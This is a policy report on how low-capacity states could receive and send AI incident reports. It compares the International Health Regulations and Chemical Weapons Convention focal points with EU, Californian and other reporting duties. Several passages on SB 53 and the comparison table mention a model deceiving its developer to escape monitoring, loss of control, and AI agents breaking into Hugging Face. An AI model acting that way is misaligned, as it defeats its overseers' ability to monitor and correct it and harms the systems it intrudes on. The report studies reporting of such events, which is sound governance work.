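# National focal points for AI incident reporting in low-capacity states

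## What a national focal point does

A national focal point is the one office through which a state sends and receives urgent reports under an international agreement. Governments have built worldwide networks of these offices for dangerous disease outbreaks and for chemical weapons, but not for artificial intelligence (AI). If an AI system caused serious harm in a state with a small administration, the rest of the world might not hear of it in time.

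As of late 2026, what a national focal point learns about AI incidents would depend largely on companies. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies choose how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of its intended limits. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, reports in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI firms, companies that AI agents had broken into, and government evaluators. A small state may have no AI firm or evaluator of its own, so its focal point would have to rely on breached companies or outside researchers to report incidents.

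Governments have begun to discuss alternatives. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents, but it links only those two governments (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). A month later Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested that interested countries start a voluntary reporting pilot that would cover near misses as well as failures (CNA, *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*, 2026). Finland and Norway said that expert talks would follow, with no timetable (EconoTimes, *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports*, 2026). Any scheme that grows beyond a few willing states will need a contact office in each participating state, and the two older networks have considerable experience with such offices.

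### Reporting sudden events: the International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations (IHR), revised in 2005, are the rules under which states report dangerous health events to the World Health Organization (WHO). They bind 196 countries, and the latest amended text, current since 19 September 2025, applies to 182 of these, according to WHO's overview page, *International Health Regulations*. *Current practice in implementing the IHR provisions* (Dolea, 2023), a presentation by the head of WHO's IHR secretariat, lists the focal point first among six main obligations on states.

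Article 4 of the IHR, as circulated in amended form in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), gives the focal point two functions. It sends urgent communications to WHO on the state's behalf. It also shares information with the relevant parts of the state's own administration and gathers their input, including from surveillance staff, border posts, hospitals and other government departments. This second function is easy to overlook, but a warning protects nobody if the focal point doesn't pass it on. Reporting to WHO also depends on it, because the focal point can report only what the rest of the government tells it.

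The focal point must be reachable at all times, as must WHO's own contact points. It must also be a national centre, not an individual, as Packer, Halabi and colleagues (2021) point out in *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*. The 2024 amendments added a National IHR Authority, which coordinates how a state carries out the rules as a whole. A state may give both roles to one body, which helps a small administration save resources.

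Several deadlines govern a report:

- Local and intermediate health authorities must report urgent events up the line immediately.
- National officials then have 48 hours to assess the event. They use a decision instrument, a fixed set of questions that tells them whether it must go to WHO.
- If the event may be an emergency of international concern, the state must notify WHO through its focal point within 24 hours of that assessment.
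- If WHO hears of an event from another source and sends a verification request, the state has 24 hours to reply or at least acknowledge it, and to supply whatever information it has on the event's status.

Under the rules, then, WHO should hear within about 72 hours of the news reaching the national level. The 24-hour limit starts only when the assessment is done, so a state can meet it and still report an outbreak that is weeks old. When the rules were new, Baker and Fidler (2006), in *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, expected timeliness to depend more on events at local and intermediate levels than on the last message from the capital to WHO.

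After notifying WHO, the state must keep sending details as it learns them (case numbers, laboratory results, control measures) and must report, when necessary, the difficulties it faces and the support it needs. If it has too little information to complete the decision instrument, it should still keep WHO advised and consult it. States must also tell WHO, as far as practicable within 24 hours, about certain risks they identify outside their own territory, such as an infected traveller arriving from abroad. A similar rule would be useful in an AI network, because harm can appear in one state while the developer or the servers are in another.

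The UK Government's *International Health Regulations 2005*, the communications protocol for the British focal point, describes the routine in a well-staffed state. The UK Health Security Agency is the focal point for all four nations of the United Kingdom, the Overseas Territories and the Crown Dependencies. It answers a telephone and a mailbox around the clock, and anyone with urgent news rings first and then sends the details in writing. For most events, the agency makes an initial judgement with its own disease experts and, if the event is outside England, with the health authorities of the territory concerned. If the event is notifiable, the agency drafts a formal notification with its reasons, gets sign-off from the health ministry and sends the document to WHO, all within 24 hours of the assessment. WHO telephones or emails the agency about urgent matters and posts others on a secure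 website, and the agency passes the news to public health and government leads in each territory.

A report from an Overseas Territory, for example, passes through a local health authority, a national agency and a ministry in a single day. Each needs someone available who knows what the message is and what to do with it.

### Declaring what is already known: the Chemical Weapons Convention

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) requires each member state to designate or establish a National Authority as its "national focal point for effective liaison" with other members and with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty. When the treaty takes effect for a state, the state must tell the OPCW which office it has chosen. It must also inform the OPCW of the laws and administrative measures it has adopted.

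A National Authority mostly sends declarations. Within 30 days of the Chemical Weapons Convention taking effect, a state must declare whether it has any chemical weapons and, if so, exactly where and how many, as set out in OPCW's *Article III*. Article VI requires it to declare relevant industrial chemicals and facilities by the same deadline, and again every year. The OPCW's legal office drew up a template for states, the *Model Decree on the Establishment of a National Authority* (2008). Its explanatory note lists the functions a state must be able to perform, including compiling trade and production data, licensing facilities, answering requests for clarification and helping OPCW inspectors on their visits.

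The main difference between the two networks is that an IHR focal point reports sudden events, while a National Authority mostly describes facilities, chemicals and laws that the state already knows about, on scheduled dates. Some of a National Authority's work, such as a request for assistance, arrives without warning, but most does not.

The difference affects staffing. The OPCW considers one or two people inside an existing ministry enough for a state with no chemical weapons and little or no chemical industry to declare. Two people can prepare an annual declaration, but they cannot staff a telephone continuously. Covering all 168 hours of a week takes at least five people working 40 hours each, even without allowing for illness or leave. An on-call rota needs fewer people, though still more than one, and whoever is on call must be able to reach experts and superiors at night. The same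 office could therefore meet a state's chemical weapons duties but fail to meet its health duties.

The IHR is a relevant model because AI incidents are often sudden, but the CWC is relevant too. Under Article 4 of the IHR, a focal point gathers input from within the state's own administration. The CWC also covers private industry, so the model decree empowers the National Authority's secretariat to require information from any person or company where the information bears on the treaty. Much of the evidence about an AI incident is in a developer's logs, so an AI focal point would probably need legal powers similar to those under the CWC as well as the speed of the IHR network, which is a lot to ask of a small ministry.

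### AI incidents and low-capacity states

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines it more fully as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. It uses the term "AI hazard" where such harm is plausible but has not happened. Other definitions count near misses as incidents. A "serious" incident is one that passes a legal threshold, which varies between laws.

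A warning network that waits for confirmed harm will receive reports later than one that also counts near misses. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) draws on the IHR in proposing criteria for which incidents need an international response. Under the IHR, countries must report some diseases, such as smallpox, to WHO at the first case. The paper's framework similarly calls for immediate escalation if an AI system has helped someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone has stolen a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), or if the developer has lost control of the model. Part of the paper's argument is that nobody has complete information in such cases, since the developer may see the dangerous act but not the resulting harm, which may appear in another country.

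The analogy with outbreaks is limited, as Gomez and colleagues also note, because some AI harms build up slowly across millions of conversations, with no moment at which a 24-hour clock could start. A focal point works for distinct events, but it is much less clear what it should do about a harm with no clear start or end.

A low-capacity state is one that lacks the staff, law, money or technical systems to carry out a reporting duty unaided. This can include a rich microstate with too few officials for a night rota, or a large economy that has plenty of officials but no law letting them demand a company's records. Whether a state has enough capacity depends on the duty, as the example of the two-person National Authority shows.

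Low capacity is also different from unwillingness. Baker and Fidler list five kinds of barrier to disease reporting: technical, resource, governance, legal and political. A shortage of trained staff is a technical and resource barrier. The political barrier is the fear that a report will hurt the country's trade and tourism, and a state with excellent laboratories can fear this as much as any other. Training and money help with a shortage of staff but do little about a government that doesn't want to report. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside, since in both cases the central body (the international organisation that collects the reports) receives none.

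### The steps a report must survive

Baker and Fidler describe disease surveillance as a structure that runs from local officials through intermediate and national officials to WHO. The equivalent path for an AI incident has six steps, and a report can stop at any of them.

1. An office exists and has powers. The state has named it, the central body has working contact details, and the law lets it obtain information and send reports.
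2. Someone detects the event. A hospital, bank, company or computer emergency response team (CERT, the body that handles cyber incidents in a country) notices the harm and suspects that an AI system played a part.
3. The office hears of it. Whoever noticed the event knows that the focal point exists and has a reason, or an obligation, to tell it.
4. The office judges the event notifiable. Somebody there can apply the criteria to incomplete technical evidence.
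5. The office gets clearance. Where a minister or another department must approve the report, they do so quickly.
6. The office sends the report, in a form the central body can use, and someone stays available for the questions that follow.

A report must pass through all six steps, so even a small failure rate at each can stop many reports. As an illustration, if each step succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, about 53% of reports (0.9⁶) would get through. In practice the steps are not independent, because a state that is short of staff at one is probably short at others. Failures would therefore tend to be concentrated in particular states, and a network could look reliable on average while some of its members almost never report.

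When Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria against ten incidents, they found that the triggers for escalation depended on agreed definitions, which in turn depended on data that somebody could collect, so a gap in the data affected the final decision. They did not test the offices that would have to apply the criteria, but their finding suggests that a better form at step four will not help a state where nobody detects the event at step two.

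Verification requests partly relieve a state of the need to notice incidents first. If the central body learns of an incident from a newspaper, a company or another government, it can ask the focal point about it directly. The state still needs an office that can find out what happened, obtain clearance where required, and answer. Under the IHR, that office has 24 hours to send at least a first reply.

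## AI incident reporting duties and authorities in 2026

An AI focal point could pass on only the incidents reported to it, and in late 2026 few laws require companies to report AI incidents to any government. The most developed are the European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which both require companies to report to an authority within the same legal system. The International Health Regulations (IHR) instead bind states and leave each one to arrange how its hospitals and laboratories report domestically. An AI network would need both domestic and international reporting duties, and so far only some of the domestic duties exist.

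### The EU AI Act and high-risk systems

Article 73 of the AI Act applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include certain systems for critical infrastructure, policing and the courts, as well as AI in some regulated products. Providers must report serious incidents to national authorities, so that the authorities can detect risks early and act quickly, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out the legal definition. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes any of the following:

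- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A provider has two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report any other incident. Providers do not have to report near misses. The definition also covers only "irreversible" disruption of infrastructure, so a power cut that engineers repair the next day might not qualify as an infrastructure incident, though it could still qualify if somebody died. The two-day limit is shorter than the roughly 72 hours that the IHR allow at national level. The 15-day limit is much longer, and it covers only the first step, the company's report to a regulator.

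The Commission expected these rules to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, changed the timetable by postponing Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which determine which systems are high-risk and set many of the duties attached to them. It was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the original start date (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The postponed sections will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in a list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

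The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules in Chapter III of the EU AI Act, but it is unclear whether this also delays incident reporting under Article 73. That article lies outside Chapter III, and the Omnibus does not list it among the postponed provisions. *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados, gives 2 August 2026 as the general start date for everything not yet applicable. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, counted incident reporting among the duties facing delay, but it wrote before the law was adopted. The most plausible reading is that Article 73 has applied since August 2026 but covers almost no systems, because the rules that make a system legally high-risk have not started.

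Some older systems may never come under the duty. The Act will apply to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if the design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

The Omnibus also changes who receives certain reports. Providers of high-risk systems will generally report to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, if they also built the general-purpose model the system runs on, or if the system runs within a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities remain responsible for some systems that run on a company's own model, including those for critical infrastructure and the courts. The AI Office must promptly pass the information to the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based,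 but the same paragraph does not expressly require it to tell the state where the harm happened. A small member state could therefore have all the victims and not hear from the AI Office. The arrangement does not cover reporting to states outside the EU.

Each member state has a "single point of contact" under the Act, which is close to a focal point. If a national authority suspects a company supervised by the AI Office of breaking the rules, it can use this contact to ask the Office to assess the case. The request must name the company, describe the facts and give reasons, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. Four months may be adequate for enforcement, but it is far too slow for a warning.

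The AI Office can demand information, inspect business premises and order a company to give it access to an AI system. If a company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can impose a penalty for each day of delay, of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. Few small states could credibly threaten such penalties, because a company could leave their market.

Even EU member states have had difficulty setting up national offices to receive incident reports, though most are wealthy and all had a legal deadline. EU lawmakers cited delays in creating national governance structures as one reason for amending the Act.

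### General-purpose models

A separate duty covers the most capable general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that providers can be fined for breaching this duty, but that they must report only "without undue delay" rather than by a fixed deadline.

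The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets the missing deadlines. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. For deaths and infrastructure disruptions, a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to require a report. The company then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It may group similar incidents if it meets the deadline for the earliest one. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose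 AI models*.

The Code treats near misses differently, but here too the provider decides whether to disclose them. If it judges that a near miss has materially undermined its case for accepting the model's risks, it updates the safety documents it has filed with the AI Office. This is the quickest way for the regulator to learn of the event.

Events in 2026 showed that the reporting threshold is uncertain. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that the Act may not have required a report that OpenAI submitted. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the law covered the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but may not cover future incidents. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter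 #115*). A regulator with legal powers and a large market can at least ask such questions when it doubts that the reports are complete.

### California and New York

SB 53 covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which is ten times the EU's figure. Their developers must report a "critical safety incident". Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition, which has four parts:

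- somebody gains access to the model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of the model, and death or injury results
- the model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk (deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count)

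The developer has 15 days to report an incident to the California Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition of a reportable incident. An earlier version would have set a much higher threshold of death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage.

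Deception is the only one of the four that covers an event before anyone is harmed. As a result, the two legal systems differ in some odd ways, which the table shows for three invented cases. The table assumes that the company and model fall under each set of rules and that the company has signed the EU Code.

| Event | EU, Article 73 | EU Code of Practice | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | Report within 5 days | No report |
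| A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which materially raises catastrophic risk, but causes no harm | No report | Perhaps an update to safety documents | Report within 15 days |
| An AI system causes serious and irreversible damage to a power grid | Report within 2 days, once the high-risk rules apply | Report within 2 days | Report only if the event fits one of the four categories |

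A state that relied on foreign regulators for information would hear of different events depending on which regulator shared its reports. The two systems also share some gaps. Gomez and colleagues, whose comparison Schwab and colleagues summarise, found no mechanism in either for adding up related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold. If a faulty AI system did modest damage in thirty countries, perhaps none of the incidents would trigger a report.

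### Reporting duties in twenty middle powers

Schwab and colleagues searched for comparable duties in twenty "AI middle powers", their term for jurisdictions that host no frontier AI developer but have influence as markets or rule-makers. They include the EU itself, rich states such as Japan and Canada, and poorer ones such as Kenya, Nigeria and India. Between June and July 2026 the researchers read laws, official guidance, national strategies and bills. They recorded a "confirmed absence" only after completing a fixed search and putting the results to an outside expert. A confirmed absence is therefore better evidence than a gap in an ordinary list of policies, but the country may still have such a rule, particularly since the researchers left out defence and national security.

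The mapping contains 105 records on serious incident reporting, of which 27 are operative provisions and 78 are confirmed absences. These counts don't show the share of countries without a duty, because one jurisdiction can contribute several records. Ten of the 20 jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates have none of any kind, and France and Germany have only the one that comes from EU law. The other ten have at least one provision.

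Some of the 27 "operative" provisions are operative only in a loose sense, since they are recommendations, commitments or clauses in bills that no parliament has passed. Schwab and colleagues argue that an enforceable duty needs a body to report to, an event that triggers the report, a deadline, and a consequence for failing to report. Only six provisions set a deadline in hours or days, and 19 state no consequence. Three have both a deadline and a consequence: the EU's Article 73, the Omnibus provision that redirects some reports to the AI Office, and a Brazilian resolution that requires courts to report harmful events involving generative AI within 72 hours. No jurisdiction has a binding duty to report a near miss.

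Nine provisions apply to the provider of the AI system or model, which usually knows most about what went wrong. Only three are binding and in force, all of them European. Schwab and colleagues count Article 73 and the Omnibus provision derived from it among these three. If those two have little to apply to before December 2027, the duty for general-purpose AI in Article 55 is the only one with much practical effect today.

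Elsewhere, the duty tends to fall on organizations further from the model. In South Korea it falls on financial companies, in Israel on deployers and financial bodies, and in Japan on public bodies and their suppliers. Eight of the 27 provisions apply to governments. Six are plans for reporting systems that do not yet operate. The other two, from Brazil and Japan, have public bodies report to another part of the same state.

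Many of these countries have added AI to existing reporting channels, such as those for cyberattacks, money laundering or data breaches. This suits a small administration because the staff, the legal powers and the habit of reporting are already there. But these channels keep their original reporting criteria, so an AI failure that leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment may require no report, however much damage it does. Israel has partly solved this by telling financial bodies to file a report when generative AI or deepfakes give rise to suspicion. South Korea goes further in one respect by asking companies in its financial guidelines to report an AI incident that may happen if it could threaten the wider financial system, but the guidelines are voluntary and carry no penalty.

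The mapping also shows which offices would be likely to receive a report. Schwab and colleagues identified 144 public bodies with some role in governing AI, mostly ministries and regulators that existed before they took on AI. Only 31 were created for AI, and just four of those have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan office that has been proposed in a bill but not yet created. In most of these places, an AI focal point would therefore have to rely on other agencies to compel a company to answer.

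Lack of money does not explain the gaps. Canada has an institute that evaluates advanced models, and the United Arab Emirates has an active financial supervisor, but neither country has attached a reporting duty to these bodies. A Canadian expert interviewed by the researchers did not expect a general AI law because the government's priority is commercialising the technology, which is a matter of political choice more than capacity.

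### Grades for 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in Beijing, grades 24 countries from S (highest) to D on 22 aspects of their readiness for advanced AI. Six countries earn one of the top two grades for incident reporting, which require an official channel for AI incidents, a formal duty to report them, and a public record, since 2024, of an authority receiving or handling a specific case.

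A separate grade covers the exchange of risk information across borders. To earn either of the top two marks, a country must have joined a multinational exercise with an AI scenario and either signed an agreement to share information on AI risks or issued a joint warning or guidance with a foreign institution. Seven countries qualify, while 16 have well-established monitoring of AI risks and 14 participate substantially in international AI bodies. Governments have evidently found it easier to publish warnings and attend meetings than to collect and share reports.

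These grades rest on public evidence, so a country that handles incidents discreetly will score badly. The World Internet Conference also ignores general cybersecurity rules that do not mention AI. A country therefore gets little credit for a capable CERT that would handle an AI-driven attack under its ordinary powers, and the figure of six may understate what governments could do. However, a single handled case is weak evidence that a channel would work at night or under pressure.

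High-income countries score well above the other two groups overall. The upper-middle-income group and the poorest group score about the same. But the poorest group has only three members (Egypt, Ethiopia and India), too few to say much about low-capacity states in general.

### India, Kenya and Nigeria

In the mapping by Schwab and colleagues, India has more reporting provisions than any other jurisdiction except the EU. Its five provisions apply to public authorities, suppliers, deployers and online intermediaries, but not to model providers. The most practical ones involve reporting to CERT-In, the national CERT. Organisations already had six hours to report certain cyber incidents to CERT-In, and its guidance now names attacks in which AI helped to exploit a vulnerability. India therefore has a working office and a short deadline for one important kind of AI incident, but not for incidents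 such as a medical chatbot harming patients without a security breach.

India has also avoided penalties in some areas. Its guidelines describe a national AI incident database where people could report without fear of punishment, and a committee on AI in finance recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to encourage early disclosure. This approach may suit a state that could not enforce heavy fines, but it may not produce many reports, because companies face no penalty for failing to report.

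Kenya's 2025 national strategy commits the government to a reporting channel for AI, but the government has not yet established one. A bill before a parliamentary committee would create an Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner with enforcement powers. Until the bill passes, Kenya has no binding law on general-purpose AI, and anyone reporting an incident to the government would have to go through another agency.

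Nigeria's digital economy bill, also in committee, would let a regulator accredit AI auditors and would require a minister to publish a yearly report on compliance. Schwab and colleagues found no duty in the bill to report serious incidents, so even if it became law, a focal point in Nigeria would still have no legal basis to expect reports from companies.

Together the two comparisons cover only five of the world's poorer states, and they probably make the rest look better prepared than they are. Schwab and colleagues chose jurisdictions partly by the languages their team could read, and the World Internet Conference considered how much information each country publishes. States with no AI strategy, no bill and a rarely updated government website are unlikely to appear in such samples, and a focal point in those states would have the least to build on.

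### A common form, but no common address

The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, gives governments and companies a shared way to describe an incident. It has 29 criteria, including what happened, which systems were involved, and the type and severity of the harm. Countries can adapt it to their own rules. The European Commission has said it wants its approach to incident reporting to align with the framework, and Sidhu and colleagues describe it as a benchmark meant for use across jurisdictions and sectors.

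A ready-made form saves a small office work and makes its reports comparable with those of other states, though some of the answers would still have to come from the developer. Unlike the IHR, which have WHO, the framework has no central body to which a ministry could send its report after completing all 29 criteria.

Several international bodies now deal with AI, and most of those below are recent:

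- The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence about the technology, and it released a preliminary report in July 2026.
- The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for discussion, first met in Geneva the same month.
- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government institutes that test AI models jointly.
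- The World AI Cooperation Organization began in July 2026, when 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. Its purposes include promoting safe and fair AI development.
- FIRST and APCERT, two older networks, connect CERTs worldwide and in the Asia-Pacific region respectively.

The World Internet Conference describes these bodies as assessing, discussing, testing and cooperating. None appears to have a mandate to receive AI incident reports from governments. The Conference lists cross-border contact points and response deadlines among the things countries still need to create.

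Poorer states have had little part in writing the existing international rules. According to Schwab and colleagues, none of the eleven non-member countries that helped negotiate the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI was from Africa or South Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the relevant committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final.

A government that discovered a dangerous AI incident in December 2026 would therefore have to improvise. It could contact the developer, a friendly government or the AI Office in Brussels, or ask its CERT to alert colleagues abroad. The CERT networks are probably the most useful option for a small state, because their members already know whom to call. But they exist for cyber incidents, and a CERT might not hear about an AI failure that involved no attack on a computer system.

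## Appointing an authority and giving it legal powers: the chemical weapons record

Almost every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has named an office to deal with the treaty, but about a third have not reported adopting all the laws that the OPCW treats as the minimum. According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 192 of the 193 members, all but Somalia, had a National Authority on 31 July 2025. Only 130 had reported laws that cover the whole minimum. Another 36 had reported laws that cover part of it, and 27 had either adopted none or not reported any to the OPCW.

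A government can name an office in a letter to the OPCW, but giving that office powers over companies usually requires passing a law, which is slower and can fail for reasons unrelated to chemicals. If an AI incident reporting network were judged only by how many countries had named a contact office, it could look nearly complete even though many of those offices had no legal right to ask a company what had happened.

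### The seven initial measures

In 2013 the OPCW's members replaced criteria they considered obsolete with the ones the OPCW still uses. The minimum is seven "initial measures", which apply even to a state with no chemical weapons and no factory to declare. Some of these measures concern particular chemicals, which the treaty sorts into three lists, called schedules, with the strictest rules for Schedule 1.

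| Initial measure | What it does | States reporting it in full, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| National Authority | Names the office that deals with the OPCW and other members | 192 |
| Prohibitions | Forbids people and companies to do what the treaty forbids states to do | 153 for chemical weapons, 140 for scheduled chemicals |
| Penalties | Punishes anyone who breaks those prohibitions | 150 for chemical weapons, 139 for scheduled chemicals |
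| Definitions | Gives terms such as "toxic chemical" the treaty's meaning | 139 to 148, depending on the term |
| Basis for regulations | Lets ministries issue detailed rules under the law | 142 |
| Control of chemicals | Makes companies report imports and exports, among other things | 133 to 136, depending on the schedule |
| Reach abroad | Applies the criminal law to the state's own nationals anywhere | 132 |

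States have found it easier to ban chemical weapons than to make companies report their trade in chemicals. One likely reason is that a ban can be a single clause in a penal code, while a reporting duty needs forms, deadlines, an office to receive the data and a penalty for companies that don't send it. Fifty-nine states have a National Authority but have not reported imposing a full duty on companies to supply data on trade in Schedule 2 chemicals, although 11 of them have a partial duty. An AI authority would depend more on the power to require reports than on a ban.

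Part of the gap is only a matter of form. Some countries put every crime into one general code, which leaves no natural place for the treaty's definitions. Others have a clause that gives terms in any treaty they have joined the same meaning in domestic law. If a state has no such clause, the OPCW asks the government how domestic law treats terms defined in treaties and then makes a judgement. A missing definition may therefore be less serious than a missing reporting duty.

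States with declarable chemical factories must also adopt "additional measures", and 126 states have adopted at least one, up from 93 in 2013. The measures include access for inspectors, which 118 states have reported in full, and protection for confidential information, which 127 have. AI developers would probably press for similar protection before handing over logs that show how their systems work.

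### Which states lack the law

Africa has the largest shortfall, and Eastern Europe has none. The table gives the OPCW's count for each of its regional groups. The last column shows how many states gave the OPCW any information about their laws in the year to July 2025.

| Regional group | Members | All initial measures | Some | None reported | Sent an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 52 | 25 | 11 | 16 | 30 |
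| Asia | 56 | 38 | 11 | 7 | 36 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 18 | 11 | 4 | 23 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 26 | 3 | 0 | 29 |

Poverty only partly explains which states lack complete legislation. Burundi, the Central African Republic, Liberia and Mali all count as having complete legislation, while Kuwait, Bahrain, Brunei, Iceland, Andorra and San Marino have only partial legislation. Iceland, Andorra and San Marino are the only Western states without complete legislation, and the OPCW says they have struggled to make it a priority. Small size does not fully explain the gaps either, since Monaco, Nauru and Palau have complete legislation.

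Some of these governments are engaged internationally, but an office can take part in this work and still lack the law it needs at home. Trinidad and Tobago hosted the twenty-seventh regional meeting of National Authorities in Latin America and the Caribbean in July 2026, and it chairs the regional network jointly with Bolivia, according to its Ministry of Foreign and CARICOM Affairs' *Opening Remarks by the Honourable Minister of Foreign and CARICOM Affairs* (2026). A year earlier, the OPCW had listed both countries as having only some of the initial measures.

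### The pace since 1997

The CWC took effect in 1997. By October 2003, about 60% of members had told the OPCW what measures they had taken, and about a third said they had laws covering all the key areas, according to *Capacity Building to Prevent and Respond to Chemical Terrorism* (2025), a blog article. That month the members adopted an action plan to improve this record and asked every state to send the OPCW the full text of its laws. Their annual conference called on states six times between 2003 and 2009 to help one another with this work.

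By 2013, 107 of 189 members (57%) had complete legislation, and by 2025 the share was 67%. If the 2003 figure is right, the share rose by more than 20 percentage points in the decade after the action plan and by about 11 over the next 12 years. The comparison is rough because the criteria changed in 2013, and it cannot establish that the plan caused the earlier rise.

The later figures all use the same criteria, so they are a better guide to the current pace. The number of states with complete law grew by 23 in 12 years, or about 1.9 a year. If that pace continued, the remaining 63 states would need about 33 more years, until around 2058. This extrapolation could be too optimistic, because the states that found the task easiest have probably finished it, and new members can add to the backlog (Angola and Myanmar joined in 2015 and still have only partial law). Progress could also be faster,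 since most of the remaining states have a bill in draft and several bills could pass in the same year.

The number of states with no reported law has fallen somewhat faster in proportion, from 47 to 27. The number with partial law has hardly changed, at 35 in 2013 and 36 in 2025, because about as many states have entered that group as have left it. Partial law can last a long time, because a government that has passed a ban may feel it has dealt with the subject, and the remaining work is technical and has few supporters in parliament.

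### How reliable the figures are

All of these counts rely on what states report about themselves, and the states that most need the OPCW's help are the least likely to answer its annual request for an update. In 2025 the OPCW received 136 replies. Only 9 of the 27 states with no reported law replied (33%). The OPCW's country lists show that 24 of the 36 states with partial law replied (67%), as did 103 of the 130 with complete law (79%).

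A state may fail to reply for the same reason it has no law, such as an office with one overworked official. A government with nothing to report may also prefer not to reply. The OPCW generally leaves a state's status unchanged when it receives no answer, so some entries are very old. Kiribati and Niue count as complete based on information last updated in 2010, three years before the present criteria existed. Equatorial Guinea is listed as having a law "under development and consideration", but its entry dates from 2007.

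Even the states that reply may not know what domestic law they have on the treaty. Some have told the OPCW that they have no full overview, partly because ministries don't tell the National Authority when they change something. Some states reported less law in 2025 than in earlier years, and a few corrected their answers after the OPCW queried them.

For 2013, the OPCW shows 177 states with rules on initial declarations by factories, although only 142 states had any legislation at all that year. The 2025 figure is 159. Either the early returns included measures other than law, or some were wrong.

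The text of most states' laws can be checked, because the OPCW has received some or all of the texts from 159 states. At least seven others say they have legislation but have supplied none of it.

The OPCW received 53 replies in 2014, 105 in 2022 and 140 in 2024, and it attributes the recent high numbers partly to reminders and follow-up questions. Since 2020 states have also been able to reply on a website that keeps their earlier answers, so a new official can see what a predecessor wrote. In 2025, 40% of submissions came through the website. But reminders have much less effect on whether parliaments pass laws, and the number of laws has grown far more slowly than the number of replies.

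### The list that changed in 2020

A law that fully implements the treaty can become outdated when the treaty changes. In November 2019, the CWC's members agreed to add Novichok nerve agents and other chemicals to Schedule 1. The change took effect for every member on 7 June 2020, 180 days after the OPCW's Director-General notified them of it.

Five years later, fewer than half the members had confirmed that the change was in force in their national law. As of 31 July 2025, the OPCW counted 82 states where it was in force, either because they had amended their rules or because they did not need to. Another 12 were working on it. The remaining 99 had either made no amendment or not told the OPCW of any, and the published figures do not separate these two groups.

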